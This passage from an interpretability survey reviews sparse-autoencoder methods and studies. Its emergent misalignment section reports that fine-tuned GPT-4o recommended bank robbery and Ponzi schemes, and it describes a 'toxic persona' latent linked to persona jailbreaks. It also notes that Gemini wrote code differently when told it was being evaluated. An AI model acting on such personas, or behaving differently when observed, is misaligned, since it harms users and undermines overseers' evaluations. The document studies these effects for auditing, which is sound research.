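Steering tests sufficiency by increasing a latent or adding a direction to the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The direction doesn't have to come from an SAE. For example, *What's the plan?* (2026) takes the average activation for lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracts the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and uses the difference to change a model's rhymes. Success shows that the intervention is enough to change the output at the strength used, but not that the model normally produces the output this way.

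Patching copies part of the activations from one run of the model into another. Munigety used pairs of prompts that differed only in the names. If $\Delta$ is the model's preference for the first prompt's answer, the share of the difference that a patch restores is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

Copying the output of a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, gave 1.02, so this head alone was enough to carry over the whole difference. Another head gave −0.54, so it pushed the other way. Patching shows where a difference between two inputs passes through the network, but not which concept the difference represents.

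### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and this can distort an intervention. Let $D$ be the decoder matrix, $b$ the learned shift and $e$ the reconstruction error, so that

$$h=b+Dz+e$$

To edit a concept, a researcher changes the latent values from $z$ to $z'$. The obvious procedure is to decode $z'$ and pass the result on to the rest of the model. Substituting $b=h-Dz-e$ gives

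$$b+Dz'=h+D(z'-z)-e$$

The model therefore receives two changes at once, the intended one and the loss of $e$. Adding the error back leaves only the intended change:

$$h'=b+Dz'+e=h+D(z'-z)$$

Lamsiyah and colleagues call this an error-preserving edit. If no latent changes ($z'=z$), the edit returns the original activation exactly, so the output stays the same.

In the toy SAE from earlier, the input $(0.9, 0.1)$ activates only the first latent, with a value of 0.9. The reconstruction is $(0.9, 0)$ and the error is $(0, 0.1)$. Suppose a model predicts 3 stars plus 10 times the second entry, which gives 4 stars. The latent has no effect on this prediction because it changes only the first entry. But if a researcher sets the latent to zero and decodes, the activation becomes $(0, 0)$ and the prediction falls to 3 stars, so the latent seems to contribute one star. The drop comes entirely from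 leaving out the error. With the error added back, the activation is $(0, 0.1)$ and the prediction stays at 4.

The equations in the neutrino study do not add the reconstruction error back. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction turned the estimated direction by 0.65° on average, much more than the 0.034° attributed to latent 640. The result probably still holds. The 0.034° is a change in the estimate's error, and small turns can either increase or reduce that error, so their effects partly cancel out. More importantly, the researchers compared it with the 0.024° effect of removing unrelated latents, which discards the same reconstruction error.

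### Matched and random controls

Even an error-preserving edit needs a comparison, because almost any large enough change to an activation will affect the output. As controls for each ablation, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed 20 other latents, or sets of latents, that were active about as often as the target. Frequency matters because removing a latent active on half of all events alters far more activations than removing one active on 1%. If the target latent were no different from its controls, it would still have the largest effect of the 21 about 5% of the time.

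The removal of 194 latents shows why the control matters. Removing matched sets of the same size raised the direction error by several degrees, because some of those sets contained latents that were essential for reconstruction. If removing the clean-event group had raised the error by that much and there had been no matched sets to compare it with, the increase would have looked like strong evidence that the model uses the concept.

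Where they considered it appropriate, the researchers excluded latents active on more than 30% of events from the pool of matched controls. Latent 195 is active on 49% of events, so if they applied this exclusion when choosing its controls, all of those controls were active less often than it was. This is another reason to be cautious about latent 195's small effect on the uncertainty head.

In steering experiments, the control edit should be the same size as the edit being tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest using random directions of the same length, and also measuring outputs that the edit should not affect. If steering with a direction for unrequested charges lowers the predicted rating, but a random direction lowers it just as much, the researcher has shown only that the model is easy to disturb.

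### Edits outside the normal range

A model's later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Even with the error-preserving formula, an edit can create an activation that no input would produce, for example by giving a latent an extreme value or by activating two latents that never occur together.

Latent 973 in the neutrino model may be such a case. Its average value rises with brightness, but both raising and lowering it from its natural value made the direction estimate worse. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the latent helps keep the activation well formed and that the direction head does not use it as a measure of brightness. They would have missed this if they had only set the latent to zero.

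An edit can even succeed through a route that the model never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model's activation has three entries, and its output is the sum of the second and third:

| Input | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, patched from A along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

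The first entry distinguishes A from B but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs. The third makes their outputs differ. A patch along a direction that combines the first two entries gives B the same output as A, so the direction looks like the model's mechanism even though the patch leaves the third entry unchanged. Two checks would expose the mistake. Copying either of the first two entries alone from A to B leaves B's output at 0, and inspecting the patched activation shows a second entry of 1, a value that neither input produces.

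Researchers can keep edits realistic by using values that the latent takes on real inputs. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues wrote values from clean events into auxiliary-dominated ones and the reverse. In some versions they also removed the latents typical of the original class, to avoid contradictory combinations. None of the ten edits of this kind moved the direction estimate more than the controls did.

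### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used unsupervised discovery to find an unexpected mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million units. Its units are sparse, like those of an SAE, but it learns to imitate part of the model's computation instead of reconstructing one activation. For a given prompt, they graphed the units that contributed to the output and the estimated influences between them. Because the graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, they treat it as a source of hypotheses about the model itself.

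In the "rabbit" couplet described earlier, the researchers used the graph to trace the last word back to units that were active at the line break. Some of these units responded to the rhyme sound and others to possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The researchers labelled and grouped the units before measuring the effect of any edit. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed the rhyme unit, and in "habit" when they suppressed only "rabbit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" while activating a unit for "green" taken from another poem. This edit changed the final word only when made at the line break, so the other tokens serve as a control for the strength of the edit. In a random sample of 25 poems,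 activating the unit for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

The suppression results show that the units contribute to the choice of word, and the activation results show that they can be enough to determine it. Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Lindsey and colleagues found units for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. They chose their case studies from the prompts where the method worked, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their editing method also holds earlier layers at values derived from the graph, so the direct effects on units in those layers agree with the graph automatically and can't test it. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

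Tests on other models support part of the finding. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) checked whether editing rhyme units also changes the words before the rhyme, as it should if the model plans. The edits changed these words more than random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching to locate the rhyme information. In Gemma-3-27B, it moved to the line break, as in Claude. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching worked at the last word of the first line and had no effect at the line break, so those models may simply attend back to the word they have to rhyme with. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tests the line-break result on open models with added random controls and steering without a transcoder, which would help separate planning from effects of the method.

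### Which test supports which claim

Munigety and Lamsiyah and colleagues both propose standards for this kind of research. Munigety's methodology has five stages. Researchers state their hypotheses and criteria in advance, extract candidates, intervene on them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and finally measure how well the results work in practice. Lamsiyah and colleagues instead start from the claim and grade the evidence for it. Their table, in shortened form, covers four claims about a latent:

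| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits | A label based on selected active examples | Correct predictions on unseen examples, active and inactive | Tests with near misses and similar latents |
| The latent predicts an outcome | Correlation in the training data | Held-out performance against a relevant baseline | New conditions, equal supervision for the baseline, checks for confounders and leaks |
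| The model uses the latent | Output changes without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controlled changes to the input, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other routes |
| The latent can control the model | A few successful examples | Better results than a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-chosen baselines, tests of robustness and persistence |

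The two schemes differ on what an intervention proves. Munigety calls a latent a finding once an edit moves the output in the predicted direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues count the same result as moderate evidence, and the patching example supports their view, since an edit can have the predicted effect through a route the model never uses. Their scheme also avoids unnecessary work, because a researcher who claims only that a description fits a latent does not have to intervene.

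By the survey's standards, the evidence that the uncertainty head uses latent 640 is better than moderate. The edit had the predicted effect in four SAEs, had a much larger effect than the controls, and acted on the head's only input. The evidence for rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also better than moderate for the poems studied, but the results from Qwen and Llama make it risky to extend the claim about the line break to other models.

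Munigety's fourth stage is a useful addition to the survey's table because it repeats both the detection and the intervention under new conditions. When Munigety reworded the GPT-2 prompts, the latents for names were almost as active as before, but removing them lowered the model's preference by only 0.42 logits, compared with 0.89 in the same analysis of the original prompts. For the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Checking only whether the latents were still active would have missed these changes.

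Other results from the same study are less reliable. Munigety reports that more selective latents had smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56, but with ten latents, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Munigety also states that the three most selective latents had the three smallest effects, but in the published figures one of those three, the latent for Adam, had a larger effect (0.52) than the latent for Dan (0.41).

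In the fifth stage, Munigety estimates that a monitor built on these latents would cut the cost of a company's errors by 99%, but acknowledges that the costs and the error rate are assumptions. A more basic problem is that the monitors were calibrated to distinguish prompts where a name was the right answer from prompts that did not contain the name. GPT-2 answered such prompts correctly almost every time, so this calibration doesn't show whether the monitors would detect a wrong answer.

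## Applications to language models and their training data

Researchers also use unsupervised discovery to study how language models behave and what they learn from their training data. Hypotheses about language models are easier to test than hypotheses about a fixed historical record, such as congressional speeches from 2005, because researchers can write new prompts and collect new responses the same day. If a hypothesis is about training data, they can sometimes change the data, retrain the model and see whether its behavior changes.

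### Comparing what models write

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare models through their responses. They pass each response through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an SAE with 65,536 latents trained on the reader's activations. They record each latent's highest value on any token in the response. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the response, so the method also works for models whose activations are not accessible. The results describe the responses in a dataset but do not show how a model produced them.

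To find what distinguishes one model from the others, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of its responses on which each latent is active, then subtract the highest share among the other models. If a latent is active on 60% of the target model's responses, 35% of another model's and 20% of each remaining model's, it scores 25 percentage points. A language model writes new descriptions for the 200 latents with the largest scores and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges whether each response fits each hypothesis.

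They applied this to 1,000 chat prompts and the responses from Grok-4 and nine other leading models of 2025. Grok-4 offered further help or interaction 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second, and had about as large a lead in asking for more context to clarify the user's intent. One riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket, went through several possible readings and asked for more context. The paper's summary gives a smaller lead of 20 points for clarifying ambiguities, so the size of the effect depends on how the hypothesis is worded.

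The weakest step is the judge's scoring, which uses the same responses that the hypotheses came from. This hardly matters for a gap of 46 points, which is about 20 standard errors with 1,000 responses per model. But Jiang and colleagues count any difference above one point as valid, and one standard error is about 1.3 points for a trait found in 10% of responses. One of the two hypotheses they count as valid for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that it sometimes expresses insincere or sarcastic agreement, has a lead of 1.2 points. That hypothesis needs to be tested on a second set of responses before anyone relies on it.

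Direct prompting also found Grok-4's most distinctive trait. In this method, a language model compares the responses to each prompt and lists the differences, and a second step summarises or clusters them. The clustering version reported that Grok-4 ends by inviting further interaction, with a lead of 46.1 points. The SAE's main advantage was that it used fewer tokens, with 3.5 million for the comparisons among many models. The two prompting methods used 25.3 and 27.5 million because they had to reread the responses for each comparison. With only two sets of responses, the SAE used roughly half as many tokens as prompting, and its hypotheses were valid about as often. On film descriptions with known genres, asking GPT-5 for the main difference scored 0.90 for similarity to the correct answer, while the SAE scored 0.75.

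Jiang and colleagues also examined whether Gemini 2.5 Flash writes code differently when told that someone is evaluating it. On 2,000 programming tasks, structured, step-by-step analysis was 22 points more common with this statement than without it. Telling the model that it was deployed in production made a similar trait 18 points more common, so much of the effect may come from adding any statement of this kind. A comparison with a neutral statement would show how much is specific to evaluation.

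The researchers did use new prompts to test for changes across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They first looked for pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the response, that occurred together more often with each generation. About 70 pairs met their criteria, and they picked one largely because it interested them. This pair suggested that newer models more often personify objects when they play a character. The researchers then had GPT-4o write 185 role-play prompts. Newer models personified objects more often in their responses, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. However, the researchers had asked GPT-4o for prompts that encourage immersive storytelling, so the result may not extend to plainer role-play, such as practising for a job interview.

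### Comparing how models predict text

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict existing text. The usual measure is perplexity, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the words that come next. On about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources, the smaller versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), but such averages can hide large differences on particular kinds of text.

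For each word, Tjuatja and Neubig combine a 768-number embedding of the word in its context with the probabilities that the two models gave it. They train an SAE with 3,000 latents on these vectors. Two probabilities would barely affect the reconstruction loss alongside 768 other numbers, so the researchers scale the probabilities up to 70% of the vector's magnitude. For each latent, they collect the words that activate it most, up to 50. They keep the latent if the models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

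Larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings and vernacular speech. Versions trained for chat were better at predicting some kinds of dialogue, but their overall perplexity was much worse (13.9 for the smaller Llama, compared with 9.9 before chat training).

These findings are mostly still hypotheses. HypotheSAEs kept clicks out of SAE training, but BehaviorBox trains its SAE on inputs that include the outcome, which is the models' probabilities. This helps it learn latents related to performance, but it also lets chance patterns in the sample shape those latents, and the example words come from the same sample. Tjuatja and Neubig rely largely on qualitative inspection and suggest exploring the hypotheses further with other evaluation methods. Researchers could easily run a held-out test by collecting archaic spellings from books outside the sample and comparing the probabilities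 that each model gives them.

### Tracing a phrase to training data

Jiang and colleagues also searched training data for unexpected associations. They measured how strongly two latents go together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\big(p_{ij}/(p_i\,p_j)\big)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of texts on which each latent is active, and $p_{ij}$ is the share on which both are. The measure is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose a latent for lists is active on 5% of prompts, a latent for hope is active on 4% of responses, and both are active on 3% of prompt-response pairs. If the latents were independent, both would be active on only 0.2% of pairs, so the combination is 15 times as common as expected and the NPMI is 0.77. The researchers discard pairs of latents with similar descriptions,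 such as "dog" and "pet", because those associations are obvious.

To check the search, they planted associations by mixing ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, into 990 ordinary texts. The SAE method recovered the planted associations. A language model that read the same texts found them only in some orderings of the documents. But another SAE, with about 16,000 latents and trained on a smaller model, recovered none of the associations, probably because it often lacked the relevant latents. For instance, it had no latent described as Croatian or Slavic.

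They then searched 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open language model. Latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with latents for hope in the responses. Reading the examples showed that this was because many maths solutions contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the dataset's creators had requested as a formatting convention when they generated the solutions with another model. Direct prompting had not revealed this association.

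To test whether Tulu 3 had learned this pattern from the dataset, Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts that varied in five features and collected the model's responses. Tulu 3 used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and even used it on some coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it.

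The researchers tested the descriptions directly in this experiment by changing the prompts rather than relying on the latents. The results show what triggers the phrase. The link to the training data is an inference, but a convincing one because the phrase is so odd. Fine-tuning the model again without those sentences would confirm it.

### What human feedback rewards

Developers often train chat models on human preferences. People choose between two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices so that it can score new responses during training. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, adapted the HypotheSAEs approach to find out which traits people favor in these choices. Their method, WIMHF, subtracts the embedding of response B from that of response A and trains an SAE on the difference. Each latent represents a trait on which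 two responses can differ. Its value is positive if A has more of the trait and negative if B does. The SAEs have 32 latents, about four of which are active for each pair.

GPT-5 describes each latent, and a smaller model uses the description to judge which response in each of 300 held-out pairs has more of the trait. Movva and colleagues keep a description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the latent's values. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 latents passed, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components. A separate regression then estimates each latent's association with people's choices:

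$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

The label $y$ is 1 if people preferred A, $z_j$ is the latent's value, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Length is a covariate because people in many of these datasets prefer longer responses, and many other traits correlate with length. The table gives some of the results as changes in a response's win rate.

| Dataset | Trait of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
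|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
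| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' responses, the largest effect was a preference against refusals. In the pairs with the strongest values for refusal, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, had the opposite preference. Developers who combine datasets may therefore train a model on contradictory signals.

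The result for sustainability shows why someone should still read the examples. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators identify as politically centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain it. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. A more accurate description would be "brings up sustainability where it is irrelevant". A reward model might not learn this restriction and could penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

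Some annotators had explained in writing why they preferred a response, and the researchers had not used these explanations in the search. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active latents, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive latents. The latents therefore capture some of the reasons annotators gave for their preferences.

The weakest step is attaching the descriptions to the win rates, because the figures in the table come from the latents' values. The refusal latent, for example, occurs in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. For a dozen other concepts, the researchers tested the descriptions directly by having a language model annotate 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Responses with flippant jokes, for instance, won more often on Reddit and LMArena and less often in HH-RLHF.

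Movva and colleagues also used the refusal latent to edit a reward model's training data. They reversed the votes in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the latent had its most extreme values, then trained the model on the edited data. Accuracy on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2%. Guessing scores 25%, so the lower figure means that training on the original votes had left the model with a preference for unsafe responses. Scores on the other questions did not change significantly.

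This is strong evidence that the selected votes affect safety, because the researchers changed them and measured the outcome on a separate benchmark. It is weaker evidence that fixing the problem requires an SAE. Developers who already suspect that voters punish refusals could ask a language model to find the relevant pairs. A useful comparison would be to reverse the same number of votes among those pairs.

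The SAE helps by revealing that LMArena voters may prefer unsafe responses. Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles from individual response pairs, did not find this preference. Across five datasets, 28 of its top 50 preferences were significant, compared with 43 of 50 for WIMHF. But Movva and colleagues acknowledge that Zeng and colleagues, using another method based on prompting and clustering, also found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety.

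### Personas behind emergent misalignment

An SAE can also show what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

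Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the model on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average values rose most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They waited until after this step to read the texts that activated the latents and describe each one, so they had only ten to interpret closely.

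The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Increasing the toxic persona latent made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its average value separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

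The researchers used the same 44 prompts to select the ten latents and to produce the main steering results, so these latents probably look somewhat more effective than they would on new prompts. The suppression result is less exposed to this problem, because the researchers selected the latents by increasing them in the original model and then decreased them in other models. They also compared kinds of misbehaviour on a broader set of prompts. Increasing the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single latent reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model, so the persona is at most part of the explanation.

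A further experiment varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the evaluation. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues suggest using such latents as an early warning, but at the 5% stage a developer would find it hard to tell the warning from a false alarm, because the model would not yet have given any misaligned answers.

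Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively easy audit because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that elicited it. Other audits may have to uncover a problem nobody has noticed (they cite Marks and colleagues). They partly tested this harder case by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor could have found them by reading 100 descriptions, but could not have used steering to find out which latents mattered without knowing what misbehaviour to measure.

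*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and personas used to bypass safety training, and weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single latents raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pre-training corpus for the latents' origins and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These stories are plausible sources, but a document can match a latent without having caused the model to learn it.

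Both studies start from models that are already misaligned, so a latent could in principle be a by-product of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying the persona directions before training any misaligned model. It also compares interventions on these directions with interventions on random directions of matched size, a control the paper calls mandatory.

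### Detecting AI-written text

Schools, journals and employers use software to detect AI-written text, and people whose writing is flagged have good reason to ask why. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tried to build detectors whose decisions can be explained. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, as a conventional detector. For the explainable detectors, they trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on SAE latents, as in HypotheSAEs.

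They allowed only latents with accurate descriptions. To test each description, a language model used it to estimate how strongly each of 50 texts would activate the latent, and the rank correlation between the estimates and the true activations had to reach 0.7. The table shows results with this restriction for three sources of latents, alongside the conventional detector and one based on grammar and punctuation. COLING and RAID are public collections of human and AI-written texts. The first three columns of figures give the AUC. The last gives the share of AI-written texts in the new COLING data that each detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones.

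| Detector | COLING, similar to training data | COLING, new data | RAID | AI texts caught, COLING, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 | 53% |
| Grammar and punctuation | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 34% |
| Latents from Gemma's public SAEs | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 | 61% |
| Latents from the same SAEs, trained further on the task's texts | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 | 89% |
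| Latents from the fine-tuned detector | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 | 49% |

The conventional detector was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of text but lost much of its accuracy on the new COLING data. The best SAE version lost very little, but at this setting it would still wrongly flag 5% of texts written by people. The researchers also tested detectors on academic peer reviews, but this was too easy to be informative, since even the detector based on grammar and punctuation had an AUC that rounds to 1.

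The last two rows of the table support different claims. Latents from the fine-tuned detector can help explain what that detector responds to but, like the detector, they perform poorly on new data. The best-performing version uses the original Gemma model's activations, so its latents describe differences between human and AI-written text and cannot explain why the conventional detector wrongly flagged someone.

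These results seem to contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, whose SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar data. But that regression used the same model's activations, while Dugan and colleagues mainly compare against a fine-tuned network, which can overfit its training data. Logistic regression on the original Gemma activations might generalise just as well, in which case the SAE would contribute readable descriptions but no extra accuracy.

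As with WIMHF, the accuracy is that of the latents, not of their descriptions. For example, if a student contests a decision based on the hypothetical description "repeats the same transition phrases", the school should also know how often that description fits essays written by people.

### How the tests compare

The table lists each search with the test that provides the best evidence for its result.

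| Finding | Candidates | Selection rule | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 invites interaction (Jiang and colleagues) | SAE on a reader model | Largest lead in frequency | Judgements of the same responses |
| Newer OpenAI models personify objects in role-play (Jiang and colleagues) | SAE on a reader model | Association that grows with each generation | Responses to 185 new prompts |
| Tulu 3 learned a stock phrase (Jiang and colleagues) | SAE on a reader model | Unexpected association in training data | New prompts that vary the suspected triggers |
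| Larger models predict archaic spelling better (Tjuatja and Neubig) | SAE on embeddings and probabilities | Gap between the models' probabilities | Mainly qualitative inspection |
| LMArena voters punish refusals (Movva and colleagues) | SAE on differences between embeddings | Association with votes | Reversing votes and retraining a reward model |
| A persona controls misalignment (Wang and colleagues) | SAE on GPT-4o | Rise after fine-tuning, then effect of steering | Suppression in fine-tuned models |
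| Signs of AI-written text (Dugan and colleagues) | SAEs on Gemma 2 2B | L1-penalised regression | Accuracy on new collections of text |

The Grok-4 and BehaviorBox findings describe only the data they came from, although the Grok-4 gap is far too large to be due to chance. The role-play and detector results come from new data but involve no intervention on a model or its training. In the other three cases, the researchers intervened on the prompts for Tulu 3, the training data for the reward model and the activations for GPT-4o.

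The researchers changed a latent in GPT-4o before describing it, so the evidence that it influences misalignment is stronger than the evidence that it represents a toxic persona.

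## Errors that a separate test cannot correct

Held-out tests and interventions both start from a list of candidate concepts. According to Peng and colleagues, a latent that misses some texts that contain its concept does little harm here, because the later tests use the latent's description.

A separate test can evaluate only the candidates that reach it. A true effect becomes a finding only if the generator proposes the concept, the description fits it, and the description passes the test. If the chances of these steps are 60%, 80% and 90%, the workflow finds 43% of true effects. A perfect test would raise that to only 48%, because it can't recover effects lost in the first two steps.

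### Absorbed and split concepts

A latent can miss cases for reasons other than chance. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a latent in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent words starting with S. Its F1 was 0.81, so it missed at most 32% of such words. One was "short", which activated a separate latent for that word instead. The decoder direction of this second latent also pointed slightly toward "starts with S". Removing the second latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, but removing it had no significant effect after the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

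Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the training objective encourages it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. Two separate latents rebuild this activation with values of 1 each, which sum to 2. One latent pointing halfway between the directions rebuilds it equally well with a value of 1.41, so an SAE that penalises the sum of its latent values favours the merged latent. In a top-k SAE, the merged latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. Merging works here because "short" always starts with S. When Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on four artificial features, the SAEs recovered all four if the features occurred independently. If one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding to those cases.

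*A Is for Absorption* (2024) reports absorption in every sparse autoencoder (SAE) tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure probably understates the problem because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also describes partial absorption, in which the main latent stays weakly active.

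For a claim about a dataset, absorption alone does little damage. If the consumer group's latent for unrequested charges misses 30% of the relevant reviews, its z-score falls by about 16%. The group will probably still select it, and the annotators will mark the reviews that it missed. The evidence for absorption also comes from single tokens, whereas a whole review gives a general latent several chances to be active.

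Splitting is more harmful. Chanin and colleagues found that "starts with L" had split into one latent for capitals and another for lowercase letters. Suppose the SAE has no latent for unrequested charges in general but has ten narrow ones, for bread, water, card fees and so on, each active on a tenth of the reviews that mention such charges. If the general concept has an expected z-score of 6 in both the discovery and the held-out reviews, a single latent for it would almost certainly be selected and its description would pass the test. Each narrow latent has an expected z-score of $6/\sqrt{10}=1.9$. It has a 25% chance of being among the 20 latents selected from 2,000, and if it is selected, an accurate description of it has a 13% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the ten is selected and passes is about 28%, and the resulting hypothesis might then cover only charges for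 bread.

The separate headline hypotheses about a woman and about a man may be a mild case of splitting.

Pooling SAEs of different sizes, as Movva and colleagues did for the headlines, gives some protection, because a small SAE has room only for broad latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds this into one SAE. During training, the first few latents must rebuild the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on, so the later latents can specialise without taking cases from the general ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic artificial data, this design found a few more medium-frequency directions than similar designs did, but it still missed the rare ones and even some of the most common.

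### The part of the activation that SAEs leave out

In the same study, the fully trained SAE left about 15% of the variation in Gemma's activations unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined whether such errors are random. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's reconstruction error and tested it on other activations. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. Purely random errors would be unpredictable, so the SAEs consistently failed to capture some directions.

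Larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, at a given level of sparsity, the part of the error that the map could not predict stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part had less interpretable latents, so this part may contain few concepts that a person could name. But leaving out the unpredictable part worsened the model's predictions in proportion to that part's size, so it still matters for claims about a model.

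A consumer group studying ratings needs to know only whether the information missing from the latents predicts ratings. It can fit one predictor on the latents and another on the original embeddings, then compare their performance on the validation reviews. For the headlines, the gap between the two predictors was 0.08 in AUC. The group can then read the reviews where the embedding predictor does much better, or give them to a different generator. A gap of zero would not prove that the list is complete, because the embeddings may also lack a relevant concept.

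### Measuring recall with planted concepts

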